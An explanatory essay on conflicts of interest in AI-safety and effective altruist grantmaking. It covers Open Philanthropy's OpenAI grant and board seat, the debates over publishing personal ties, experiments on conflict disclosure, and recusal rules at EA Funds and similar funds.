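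Karnofsky's successor was Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had previously worked for him at Open Philanthropy, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. Loeber inferred from this that Karnofsky chose her to take over a permanent Open Philanthropy seat. A reader objected in the comments that the arrangement had covered only three years and had expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not imposed her. Karnofsky later described a board seat "for a few years", which fits the reader's version better.

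### The price of the seat and who benefited

In April 2017, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) criticized the price of the grant. Hoffman calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and backers had announced. He reasoned that such a small addition could not matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must want something else in return for a board seat. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that someone deciding a year later where to give or work would see OpenAI on a list of AI safety grants and conclude that it was a safe choice.

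Commenters replied that OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion but had not necessarily paid it yet. If OpenAI had much less cash available, $30 million might have been a substantial contribution. Hoffman answered that this would make the grant worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be significantly expanding an organisation whose work increased the danger from AI.

Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later showed that the commenters were right about the money. Musk, OpenAI's biggest backer in its early years, testified that he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent payments, far less than the $1 billion he had first talked of giving, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* dates these contributions from December 2015 to May 2017. Open Philanthropy's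 $30 million was about four-fifths of what Musk gave. This undermines Hoffman's argument that the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, but it strengthens his objection that the grant helped an AI developer grow.

Critics have also argued that the grant benefited Karnofsky's family. It supported the employer of his future brother-in-law, Dario Amodei. After the grant, OpenAI promoted Dario and hired Daniela Amodei. Both jobs probably helped them attract investors when they founded Anthropic. Karnofsky later disclosed that his wife owned equity in OpenAI, which had created a for-profit company by then. One critic was confident that Karnofsky had sincerely thought the grant worthwhile, but worried that the relationship had biased his judgment without his noticing.

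Karnofsky's family benefited from OpenAI's success after he funded it, but that sequence is weak evidence that the grant led to their jobs there. OpenAI had wanted Dario since 2015 and hired him before the grant. He then led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI's reputation, which could easily explain a promotion. Brockman, who had worked with Daniela at Stripe, recruited her. But her husband was already on OpenAI's board when she joined, and outsiders cannot tell whether this affected her hiring or later responsibilities. In March 2017, nobody could have known that OpenAI would create valuable equity or that Anthropic would exist. The foreseeable private benefits were smaller, mostly more money and security for an organisation where Karnofsky's housemates worked.

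### Did the grant speed up AI development?

For people worried about advanced AI, the most serious possible harm is that the grant helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. Judging whether this happened requires estimating what would have happened without the grant.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has described what he thinks would have happened without it. After rereading messages from 2016 and discussing them with Karnofsky, he wrote on an effective altruism forum that OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. Another possibility was that the original donors would have committed more. He gave "effectively 0%" probability to OpenAI never getting started. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI development, and was quite sceptical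 that it had sped it up. This was his personal view, not a formal evaluation by Open Philanthropy.

The central part of his estimate has decent support. OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. A $30 million grant could not have changed that, and OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company later that year. Some version of the 2019 fundraising would probably have happened without the grant.

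Moskovitz's confidence about other donors looks less justified. He argued that OpenAI should have been able to draw on the original pledges of up to $1 billion, including Musk's. But Musk stopped paying two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant, and he left OpenAI in early 2018. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year may have been especially useful between his departure and the 2019 fundraising. With less money, OpenAI might have cancelled some expensive experiments, or gone to investors with less impressive results and accepted worse terms. Moskovitz thought this was unlikely to matter much, because OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, to reach its next big result. He had seen investors fund another AI research company based on a good story and smaller milestones.

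The benefits of the board seat are even harder to check. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He gave no example of a decision this changed, and said that he was unsure what he could legally share and that a single director's influence is always difficult to prove. Such influence probably is difficult to prove, but it was the grant's main justification, and Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

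Karnofsky defended the grant in early 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether some of Open Philanthropy's giving might have done harm. In that interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and called the matter "highly debatable". He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions. Neither he nor Patel mentioned the shared house or the engagement in this exchange.

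The disagreement is largely about how to compare a small acceleration with a small improvement in safety. Two participants in the forum discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* made this comparison using figures that were not based on measurements. One called the grant quite likely Open Philanthropy's best. He thought that making the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an excellent trade, although he believed the true acceleration was much more than 0.001%. The other felt that a 0.1% acceleration might outweigh the same 5%, but was so uncertain that a decent argument could change his mind.

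In the same discussion, the grant's defender said he thought the money mattered much less than the people with effective altruist motives who went to work at OpenAI. He guessed that they had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, but he did not think the grant was responsible for most of them going there. Still, if Open Philanthropy's endorsement persuaded even a few talented researchers to join, it could have had a greater effect than the $30 million, which would fit Hoffman's original worry. Moskovitz's estimate concerns OpenAI's finances, so it does not cover this effect.

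## Disclosing a tie, inside the fund and in public

Open Philanthropy told the public about the shared house and the engagement when it announced the OpenAI grant. Five months later it generally stopped publishing such ties, but it still required staff to report them to colleagues. Internal disclosure lets the person who approves a grant discount an investigator's praise for a friend, ask someone else to look at the application, or reject it. Public disclosure lets donors complain or give elsewhere, and lets journalists, rejected applicants and other outsiders ask how the funder handled the tie.

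Daylian Cain, in the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure works only under three conditions. The person who hears about the conflict must be able to estimate whether, and how much, it influenced the advice. They must then be able to correct for that influence. They must also correct any harm the disclosure itself causes. Readers of the OpenAI page could not meet the first condition, because Open Philanthropy did not explain Karnofsky's part in the decision.

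Disclosure can also give people a good reason to trust a fund. In a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy in *Request for Feedback*, Hamish Hobbs thought the potential damage came more from lost trust in the process than from actual misuse of power. He suggested asking whether customers in an average pub would find a decision legitimate or fishy.

### Open Philanthropy before and after August 2017

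Readers can count how often Open Philanthropy published ties before it stopped, using a list of 202 of its grants that riceissa (2017), a volunteer who collected grant data, posted on 12 August 2017. One column appears to mark the grants with a relationship disclosure.

| Grants on the list | Number | With a disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| All other areas | 191 | 20 | 10% |
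| Total | 202 | 26 | 13% |

The six AI grants with disclosures made up $36.3 million, or 83%, of the $43.7 million that Open Philanthropy had given in that area. Without OpenAI, the share falls to 46%. Eleven grants are too few for a precise comparison, and the list does not show what the ties were. Some were probably professional, and the staff who worked on AI may have disclosed more readily than others. Still, the difference is large and is consistent with a field where funders and applicants already knew each other.

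Open Philanthropy said it stopped because its thinking about what was important to publish had changed, and because it had decided that some disclosures unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. The disclosure for its OpenAI grant stayed up. Open Philanthropy did not say which exception applied, but the second fits well, since it had counted informal relationships with OpenAI's staff among the grant's advantages.

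Removing old disclosures is harder to defend than no longer publishing new ones. A relationship may end while the web page stays up, which is a fair reason to remove some disclosures. But someone who now reads about a grant from 2016 cannot tell whether there was no tie or Open Philanthropy deleted the disclosure.

### The internal procedure

Outsiders also knew little about what happened internally. In *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* (February 2023), Kaufman looked for the conflict policies of effective altruist organisations and found only the short page on relationship disclosure for Open Philanthropy. Aaron Gertler, who worked there, commented in April 2024 that it had since published a summary of the full policy.

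As Open Philanthropy summarised it in 2025, the procedure had five steps:

1. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, people who support them financially, former employers, mentors and mentees, and anything else that might cause a conflict.
2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year, and preferably whenever something changes.
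3. The legal team reviews it, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator, and draws up a "material conflicts" list with the steps that each conflict requires.
4. Those steps range from telling the other approvers, through having an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, to recusal. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, whether another suitable reviewer is available, and how great the risk of bias or apparent unfairness is.
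5. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and any other approvers know about the conflict and the required steps.

The advance list is probably the best part of this policy, because an investigator who has already named a friend does not have to decide whether the friendship matters while the friend is waiting for money. The legal team also makes some of the judgments for the investigator, and the policy covers renewals, when it is hardest to let a friend down.

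The procedure still relies on people to report their own ties, which they often fail to do in other settings. Cain cites a survey that found less than 1% of conflicts were disclosed in scientific articles. Open Philanthropy tried to make disclosure easier by promising never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone. It also warned that failing to disclose could count as a performance issue. But it did not define a close friend or mention housemates or former partners, so an investigator would have to recognise that housemates and former partners belonged under "any other interests".

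The version of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* that was public in mid-2026 keeps nearly all of this. The legal team now "recommends mitigation measures" instead of preparing a material conflicts list. That sounds weaker, but the practice may be the same, since investigators must still tell approvers about any "required" steps. Coefficient has dropped some helpful examples from the public summary, including one of an investigator who handles a grant to a friend or romantic partner.

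The biggest addition is that Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees and potential grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with their work for Coefficient Giving. It suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. It still allows board service under certain conditions, but a seat like Karnofsky's at OpenAI would now be an exception to its general advice.

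The summary has no rule on publishing ties. Coefficient Giving commits in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to listing the vast majority of its grants, so outsiders can usually see who received money but not who knew whom. They also cannot see who reviews a conflict that involves the chief executive. The legal team consults leadership about conflicts and presumably works for it, which would have been awkward for Karnofsky's ties in 2017. For ordinary grants, a lot depends on the approver, since typically only one person besides the investigator approves the grant.

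### Privacy and suspicion

The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy started an argument about whether internal disclosure is enough. Commenting on *Request for Feedback*, Larks wrote that Open Philanthropy's silence made its work much harder to trust, because readers now had to assume "a significant chance any given decision was unfairly biased". Larks added that Open Philanthropy's general reasons for publishing less, such as the complexity of the issues and the danger of helping hostile people, had little to do with conflicts of interest.

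The 2017 figures support part of Larks's complaint. If about half of a funder's AI grants involve a tie worth disclosing, and the funder names none of them, a careful reader has to treat every AI grant as about equally likely to involve one. That casts suspicion even on grantees who knew nobody at the funder. Still, a tie does not show that a decision was biased, and Larks did not answer Open Philanthropy's separate argument about privacy.

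Privacy matters most for romantic relationships. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft would have published some past romances between fund managers and grantees, and an anonymous commenter warned that this might discourage people from applying. Others might feel pressured to reveal something personal to get a grant and regret it later. It is hard to publish the relationship without also exposing the grantee, who may be a student who needs six months' living expenses and who, unlike the grantmaker, has not accepted a position of responsibility.

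Staff may object too. A participant in the forum discussion *Why not document the relationships between people in EA orgs?* thought that most potential employees would dislike having their private lives published, and that organisations would lose good people. HowieL, another commenter on the *Request for Feedback* draft, pointed out that if a fund publishes every friendship above a precise threshold, people it leaves out can infer that the grantmaker does not consider them close friends.

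A fund can publish less without keeping everything secret. Hobbs proposed that grantmakers report any potential conflict to a third party within the organisation, who would decide how to handle it and keep a record that was private by default but available if someone raised a concern. He said the Australian Public Service does something similar, including for grants. Another commenter suggested letting applicants request a particular manager's recusal, because the fund did not plan to publish the ties of managers who stepped aside.

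A large funder could also publish how many proposed grants involved a personal tie, how many of those went to an independent reviewer, and how many it refused. These totals would show whether ties were rare and whether the procedure ever stopped a grant, though they would not help anyone judge a particular one. At a very small fund, even totals might identify people.

Publishing ties alongside grants leaves out rejected applications, a gap that neither side said much about. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who drafted the policy, did not plan to write conflict statements for rejected applicants, because the fund did not reveal who had applied. He admitted that this left many decisions without accountability. Even if donors might learn that a manager had approved a housemate's project, they would not learn that a manager had helped reject a rival's.

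### Many donors or one couple

Larks also argued that the Long-Term Future Fund had a stronger duty to publish ties than Open Philanthropy did, because the fund's donors had to rely on what it published. Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few people who presumably had access to private details and considerable influence over its work. Larks compared the fund to a company that sells shares to the public, which has to disclose much more than a private company does.

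This is a good argument about supervision. Moskovitz and Tuna can ask to see a file, question the staff and change the organisation's instructions. Someone who has given $500 to a fund can do little except stop giving, and needs to know about a problem first. Few small donors will read conflict statements closely, but a few interested readers can do so for the others, as riceissa did with Open Philanthropy's grants.

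GiveWell, a charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded that advises the general public, shows that regular disclosure is possible. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) covers social, romantic, family and financial ties between its staff and grant recipients. It discloses that one employee rented an apartment from a board member of Evidence Action, a grantee, and that another employee's husband chaired the advisory board of One for the World when the group received the first three of its four grants.

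One entry also concerns a shared house. In January 2013 Karnofsky moved in with Timothy Telleen-Lawton, an old friend of Paul Niehaus, who co-founded the charity GiveDirectly. Niehaus stayed at the house several times. GiveWell explains that Telleen-Lawton had suggested GiveDirectly to Karnofsky in 2011, that GiveWell made it a top charity in November 2012, and that Telleen-Lawton, who later joined GiveWell's staff, was not responsible for evaluating it. Readers can tell from the dates that the recommendation came before the shared house, a kind of check that the OpenAI disclosure did not allow.

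GiveWell's example is less helpful on privacy. Most of the ties it lists are former jobs, board seats and consulting work, and the recipients are mainly established organisations. Its staff give up less privacy than a grantmaker who has to publish a past relationship with an individual researcher.

Donors also disagree about what they want. HowieL had given a little to the Long-Term Future Fund and would have trusted a more general policy. Another commenter feared that references to drugs and sexual relationships would put off conservative donors. Larks replied that disclosure is supposed to let donors decide against giving. Stefan Schubert answered that losing donors this way could be good or bad, depending on what the fund had disclosed. A manager's funding of a partner is relevant to donors, but learning that two people once took drugs together may tell them very little about the grant.

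So a fund with many small donors has an additional reason to publish ties, but a fund with one main donor still has a reason to publish them, because people other than donors have a stake in its decisions. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field, so an applicant it rejects has few funders of similar size to try. Other donors may also treat its grants as endorsements, which Hoffman worried about in the case of OpenAI. If the 2017 grant did speed up AI development, the harm would fall on people who had never heard of Open Philanthropy.

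The comparison with a private company also fits less well than it did in 2020, because Coefficient now takes money from other donors too. Large donors can probably ask for details about conflicts, but Coefficient does not promise them any in the public summary of its policy.

### Experiments on the effects of disclosure

The case for disclosure depends on people making better decisions once they know about a conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether they do. One participant, the estimator, guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for being accurate. Another, the advisor, got a better look at the jar and gave the estimator a recommendation. In some versions, the advisor earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and only some estimators knew this.

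When the advisors' incentive was disclosed, estimators did not discount the biased advice enough, and the advisors exaggerated more. Cain and colleagues thought that some advisors exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, while others felt free to mislead someone who had been warned. They investigated both mechanisms again in two of the studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

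A grant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an investigator thinks a friend's project deserves 6 out of 10, but lets the friendship push the score up to 7. If the approver doesn't know about the tie, they accept a score that is one point too high. If the investigator has disclosed the tie and expects a discount, they may write 8 instead. An approver who then takes off half a point is left with 7.5, which is further from 6 than the undisclosed 7 was. In this example, disclosure improves the approver's estimate only if they take off between one and three points, and they haven't been told how much to take off.

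Cain gives several reasons why people discount too little. They tend to think of conflicts as deliberate corruption, so they trust an adviser who seems sincere, even though the bias is often unconscious. Many patients accept that conflicts affect doctors in general but cannot imagine that they affect their own. An approver may well feel the same about a colleague of five years. A frank disclosure can even make the adviser seem more trustworthy.

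People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an experiment that Cain describes, Russo and Shoemaker asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guess the year in which Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses. In the same way, an approver who reads a friend's recommendation of $100,000 might cut it to $80,000 and feel strict, even though a stranger would have suggested $50,000.

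In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Once both sides know that the adviser would benefit, refusing can seem unkind or insulting. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when the listener could decide in private. This matters at Coefficient, where the investigator is responsible for making sure that approvers know about the tie, although the legal team could easily tell them instead.

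Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the conflicting results and argued that the favourable ones often came from unrealistic designs, in which the adviser was obviously lying on purpose. An investigator who recommends a friend usually believes in the project, so the less favourable results seem more relevant. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse. They also suggested that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but investigators at a fund rarely compete in this way, because usually only one examines each application.

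Grantmaking differs from these experiments in ways that should help. An investigator works with the same approver for years, can lose their job for hiding a tie, and usually gains no money from a friend's grant. The approver can also ask questions, although with early AI safety projects it may take years to find out whether the answers were right. Most importantly, an approver who knows about the tie can do more than guess how much to discount the advice. They can give the application to an independent reviewer who hasn't seen the investigator's score, which they would have no reason to do if the tie were secret.

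The coin-jar experiments are less informative about public disclosure, because they measured how well one person used another's advice, and most outsiders learn about a grant only after the funder has made it. Publishing ties might still discourage a grantmaker from making a grant they would be embarrassed to explain, or let a critic notice a pattern across many grants, but the experiments didn't test either effect.

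## When a grantmaker must step aside

An approver who knows that a grantmaker has a personal tie to an applicant can ask for a second opinion, but the grantmaker often stays involved. Recusal takes them out of the decision. In weak recusal, they don't vote but still tell colleagues what they know about the applicant, while in strong recusal they take no part at all. Small AI safety funds have struggled with both, because the grantmaker who knows the applicant may be the only one who understands the project.

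### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy

At first, the Long-Term Future Fund had no detailed definition of a conflict. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager said that they kept applications in a spreadsheet and left a comment beside any application where they had a possible conflict or suspected that a colleague did. The others then decided whether that person should withdraw from voting. Until then, they had always agreed with the person's own judgment. Any manager could also veto a grant, so a sceptical colleague could block one that seemed to rest on friendship.

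Oliver Habryka posted a draft of more detailed rules on 5 February 2020. He had written it with the other managers and staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's own general policy for funds, also unfinished, dealt mainly with jobs and money, but Habryka wanted to name romances and shared homes. In the discussion under *Request for Feedback*, he wrote that more than half of the conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, inside and outside effective altruism, came from romantic relationships, and that the institutions' vaguer policies had hardly addressed them.

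| Tie between fund manager and applicant | Recusal? | Publication if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual partner, now or within the past year | Yes | Does not arise |
| Close relative | Yes | Does not arise |
| Partner in a substantial relationship that ended over a year ago | No | Yes |
| Metamour (a partner of one's partner) | No | Yes |
| Housemate | No | Yes |
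| Applicant employs or funds the manager's partner or very close friend | No | Yes |
| Close friend, or collaborator on a significant project | No | Disclosure required, but the draft did not specify to whom |
| Ordinary friend | No | No |

Habryka suggested rough thresholds for the vaguer terms. A past relationship was substantial if it had involved more than three dates or lasted longer than two weeks. A project was significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours of someone's time.

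The fund generally did not plan to publish recusals or the ties behind them. A manager who had once dated an applicant could therefore vote and let the fund publish the relationship, or step aside and keep it private. HowieL, a donor who commented on the draft, liked having the private option. But it gave managers a reason to step aside that was unrelated to how biased they were. If the fund needed a manager's expertise, the applicant might have to accept having a past relationship published to benefit from it.

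The draft also conflicted with CEA's general policy. CEA treated an organisation that employed a manager's intimate partner as the manager's "own organization", so the manager could not propose a grant to it, help decide on one, or argue for a colleague's proposal to fund it. Habryka's draft allowed the same manager to vote if the fund publicly disclosed the relationship. He intended his rules to supplement CEA's, so the stricter rule presumably applied, but a manager who read only the new draft could easily have thought that voting was allowed.

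### The cost of losing the expert

One commenter, willbradshaw, thought the draft was too lax. He wanted managers to step aside for close friends and current collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Habryka was unsure about close friends. He found recusal for collaborators plausible, but thought it should depend on the size and nature of the collaboration. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy funded. He believed that several people at Open Philanthropy had worked on the projects that grew into the centre, and that it would not have existed without them. He also thought they were the best informed about whether to fund it.

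Habryka's main argument was that the managers had too little time to form their own opinions about unfamiliar research. Usually only one or two of them understood a project, and they could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. An expert cannot teach four colleagues enough in that time. Habryka expected that they would either turn down the grant or take the recused expert's word for it. If they took the expert's word, their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted the expert, and the fund would look more independent than it was.

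How often recusal leaves a fund without an expert depends heavily on whether it has a second one. Suppose, for illustration, that any manager who understands a project has a one-in-three chance of being close to the applicant. If only one manager understands it, recusal leaves the fund without an expert a third of the time. If two do, and their friendships are unrelated, this happens one time in nine. In a small field, however, the two experts probably share many friends, so the figure would be somewhere between one in nine and one in three.

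Several commenters thought that weak recusal would solve most of the problem. Ozzie Gooen compared it to hiring, where the person who recommends a candidate need not interview them. He added that it would make friendships less awkward, because friends would worry less about being judged. An anonymous commenter suggested letting recused managers give their analysis and even a final recommendation, but hiding the votes and the last discussion from them so that their colleagues could disagree freely.

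Jonas Vollmer, who was running EA Funds by early 2021, made a similar case in May 2020. He thought recusal had minimal downsides, because the recused manager could still supply information and the others would have to investigate more carefully. He considered Habryka's preferred safeguard, an internal veto on grants that seemed to result from a conflict, more fragile because it relied on colleagues paying attention.

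In the cases Habryka had seen, recused people no longer seemed to argue for a grant, and if nobody else had the expertise to evaluate it, the grant became much less likely. He thought this punished applicants for getting to know grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know the projects that excited them most. An organisation whose staff could talk for hundreds of hours might learn what a recused colleague knew, but he had never seen a group succeed at this.

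Larks made the opposite objection, that weak recusal was too weak. A US Supreme Court justice who steps aside takes no part in the debate or the vote. If a fund manager with a large conflict still effectively made the decision, the policy would achieve nothing. Larks wanted other managers to research the application themselves, partly to reduce the advantage of applicants already in the community.

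Habryka worries that the fund loses recused managers' knowledge if they go quiet, but that their colleagues may simply defer to them if they keep talking. Vollmer addressed the first worry and Larks the second. Neither showed where a part-time fund would find the extra hours, and this problem is the strongest part of Habryka's case.

CEA's general policy contained a partial solution. It let managers give relevant facts about their own organisation "in a neutral way", usually in answer to questions, but did not let them advocate for it. If the same rule applied to friends, a recused manager could explain why an earlier project stalled and name two people who could confirm it, but could not say that the fund should pay $80,000. Colleagues can check an explanation much more easily than enthusiasm. The rule would be less useful for very early projects, where the manager may have little to offer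 besides enthusiasm.

Habryka also said that in practice, if the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak conflict, the managers looked for more references and other outside evidence, but usually still took those supporters' votes into account. He considered writing a rule that would give a conflicted vote less weight, depending on how serious the others judged the conflict to be, but feared that it would need rewriting every time the voting system changed. The informal approach shares the weakness found in the disclosure experiments, because people tend to discount a biased opinion too little.

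Another commenter, Ben Pace, questioned the assumption that people cannot judge those close to them. Chief executives are often close friends with their senior staff, and some have lived with them, yet many promote and fire them sensibly. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks objectivity is impossible. But a chief executive who keeps an incompetent friend will often see the company's results suffer, whereas a fund manager who gives a friend a weak grant may never find out that it was weak.

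### Large and small group houses

The anonymous commenter who wanted hidden votes could not imagine voting objectively on a roommate's grant. Habryka agreed about small houses, but he had lived in group houses of 18 or more people and spent less time with many of his housemates than with casual acquaintances. He suggested a cutoff of around seven residents might be reasonable.

The number of residents is easy to establish and is a rough guide to how much a housemate's grant matters financially to the others. If four people split the rent equally and one can no longer pay, the other three each owe a third more. With seven residents the increase is about 17%, and with 18 it is about 6%. But house size is a poor guide to how close residents are, and a manager may share a house of 18 with their best friend. A size cutoff therefore works only if the fund also has a good rule on close friends.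 Under Habryka's draft, a manager with a close friend in a large house would have disclosed the friendship but not recused themselves.

### Who decides the hard cases

Habryka first suggested a small outside board to supervise decisions about conflicts. Its default members would have been CEA staff, though he thought other people might be more widely trusted. An anonymous commenter wanted such a board to review past romances privately and decide whether each one required recusal. Someone else proposed giving the job to CEA's trustees, who already had some oversight of the fund.

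He soon became sceptical of the idea. Board members would have even less time than the fund's managers, and he associated layers of boards with organisations where nobody is really responsible and simple tasks take weeks. HowieL replied that a board could be useful without much work, because it would only have to prevent very bad decisions, not find the best one each time. HowieL added that a nonprofit sometimes needs extra supervision because it has no customers to hold it accountable. Gooen doubted that respected people would want to lend their names to a policy as lax as the draft.

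Hamish Hobbs's proposal for an internal third party who keeps private records avoids much of this bureaucracy. He thought one exchange of emails would often be enough. The third party could require recusal or publication, ask for another opinion on the grant, or let the manager carry on as usual. In the Australian Public Service, which he used as a model, an agency head or senior manager makes this choice. Hobbs's version would stop managers from judging their own conflicts and leave a record that someone could examine after a complaint, though it would not create more experts.

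The draft had no procedure for cases where several managers had ties to the same applicant. A commenter asked the fund to guarantee that at least two people would make every decision, and that nobody would become ineligible by knowing too many managers. The commenter also suggested appointing managers with fewer social connections to the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was already the only manager who lived there. He had no solution for multiple conflicts, and expected that requiring recusal for friendship would very often leave just one person to vote.

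### EA Funds' interim policy

EA Funds later moved much closer to Vollmer's position. In early 2021, while he was in charge, it announced in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* that members of the selection committee had recused themselves from some decisions under its conflict-of-interest policy. A reader asked to see the policy, and Vollmer hoped to publish it within weeks. In January 2022, after a reminder, he posted what he called a beta version of it in the comments.

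The policy applied to any relationship that could significantly bias someone's judgment, or appear to. Its examples were romantic and sexual relationships, close friendships, close working relationships and living together. Managers with such a relationship had to tell their fund's chair, and a chair had to tell the executive director. They did not have to specify the kind of relationship, but the policy encouraged them to indicate roughly how serious the conflict might be.

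By default, managers with a conflict then withdrew from the discussion and the vote. They also gave up access to the document where their colleagues evaluated the application, without reading it first, so that the others could write frankly. When the conflict involved a best friend or partner, the others voted in that document instead of the usual database. They could still ask the recused manager for facts or an opinion, as with an outside referee. This was weak recusal, but it gave more protection against pressure than Habryka's critics had been able to get from the fund in 2020.

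The policy also covered the case that Habryka had worried about. In its example, an applicant for a technical AI safety research grant lives with the only person who knows that research area well. The fund would first consider forwarding the application to another good grantmaker, but the others are too busy or, in the fund's opinion, have poor judgment. The chair and the executive director would then discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps with the trustees, and might make the grant anyway. EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one.

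Habryka would probably have reached the same result. The main difference under the interim policy is that people other than the housemate decide whether to make an exception. They may still rely on the housemate's opinion of the research, but they can look for another referee, fund a cheaper first stage, or refuse if the answers seem inadequate.

The interim policy required less public disclosure than Habryka's 2020 draft. Managers could choose to publish conflicts and recusals, but EA Funds did not have to. Donors would have learned under the draft that a manager had voted on a housemate's grant, but under the interim policy they might never learn this, even in the exceptional case where that manager's judgment decided the grant. This protects the applicant's privacy, but it also means that donors cannot tell whether exceptions are rare.

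Under the policy, the chair or executive director could advise more caution after a mild violation, issue a warning after a moderate one, and remove the manager and return the grant money after a severe one. But the policy did not require managers to describe the relationship, so a chair might not realise that a vague mention of "some conflict" referred to a partner.

EA Funds' hiring made conflicts more likely. It believed that fund managers with large networks did substantially better, and it had chosen the 2021 managers through a private process that relied on nominations. It had some evidence for this approach: candidates recommended directly by its contacts did better on anonymised work tests than those suggested by other candidates or community members. But when a fund hires managers for their connections, it loses some of that benefit each time they step aside from a decision about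 someone they know.

In practice, EA Funds seems to have been more flexible than the written default. Later in 2022, Vollmer's successor confirmed that the beta version was still the latest policy, and said that he and the fund chairs often advised managers to proceed as usual or to join the discussion without voting. One manager said they would always step aside for romantic relationships, very probably for employers and housemates, and probably for close friends. For weaker ties, this manager told colleagues but usually stayed involved. At first, they had stepped aside over even small conflicts.

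A commenter in that discussion proposed a stricter test for projects meant to reduce the risk of human extinction, under which the fund should not make a grant that would fail without the vote of the applicant's close friend. This would stop a friend from casting the deciding vote, while grants that the other managers already supported would still go through. But when only the friend understands the project, the test would block the grants that Habryka wanted to save.

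### Newer funds and platforms

EA Funds rejoined CEA on 1 July 2025, as *EA Funds and CEA are merging* had announced, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed the following year. The launch post for its successor, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, contains no rule on conflicts, although it promises quarterly reports explaining some representative grants. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was recruiting one grantmaking associate to work with him. Full-time staff have more time to investigate an applicant who is a colleague's friend, which removes part of Habryka's objection. But if one of only two grantmakers steps aside, the other must evaluate the grant alone, and that may be the associate.

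The Survival and Flourishing Fund handles recusal differently because of how it allocates money. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has taken part in four of its rounds, described the rules after his first, in 2021. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start, and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could not direct money to the organisation concerned, and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions.

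This harmed the organisation less than it would have at a committee that needs a majority. The fund's software let each recommender in turn assign $1,000 to whatever they thought would benefit most, and repeated this until the money ran out. An organisation therefore needed only one enthusiastic supporter, and if its friend on the panel stepped aside, another recommender could still fund it. For this reason, Mowshowitz thought the ban mattered less than people would expect.

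The same feature makes an undeclared tie more dangerous, because one biased recommender can fund a project that everyone else considers weak. Stepping aside also does not remove colleagues' goodwill, and colleagues seem to have favoured connected applicants in the Swedish medical research study. Mowshowitz advised applicants that associating with insiders helped, as long as it did not create a clear conflict.

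Writing as thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz reported in July 2026 that the fund's core process had stayed the same since 2021 apart from a new preliminary round. He did not mention the conflict rules specifically, but he described severe time pressure. More than 200 applications survived the preliminary round, and the fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application if divided equally. Mowshowitz spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, but a recommender with nine minutes per application is poorly placed to replace a recused expert.

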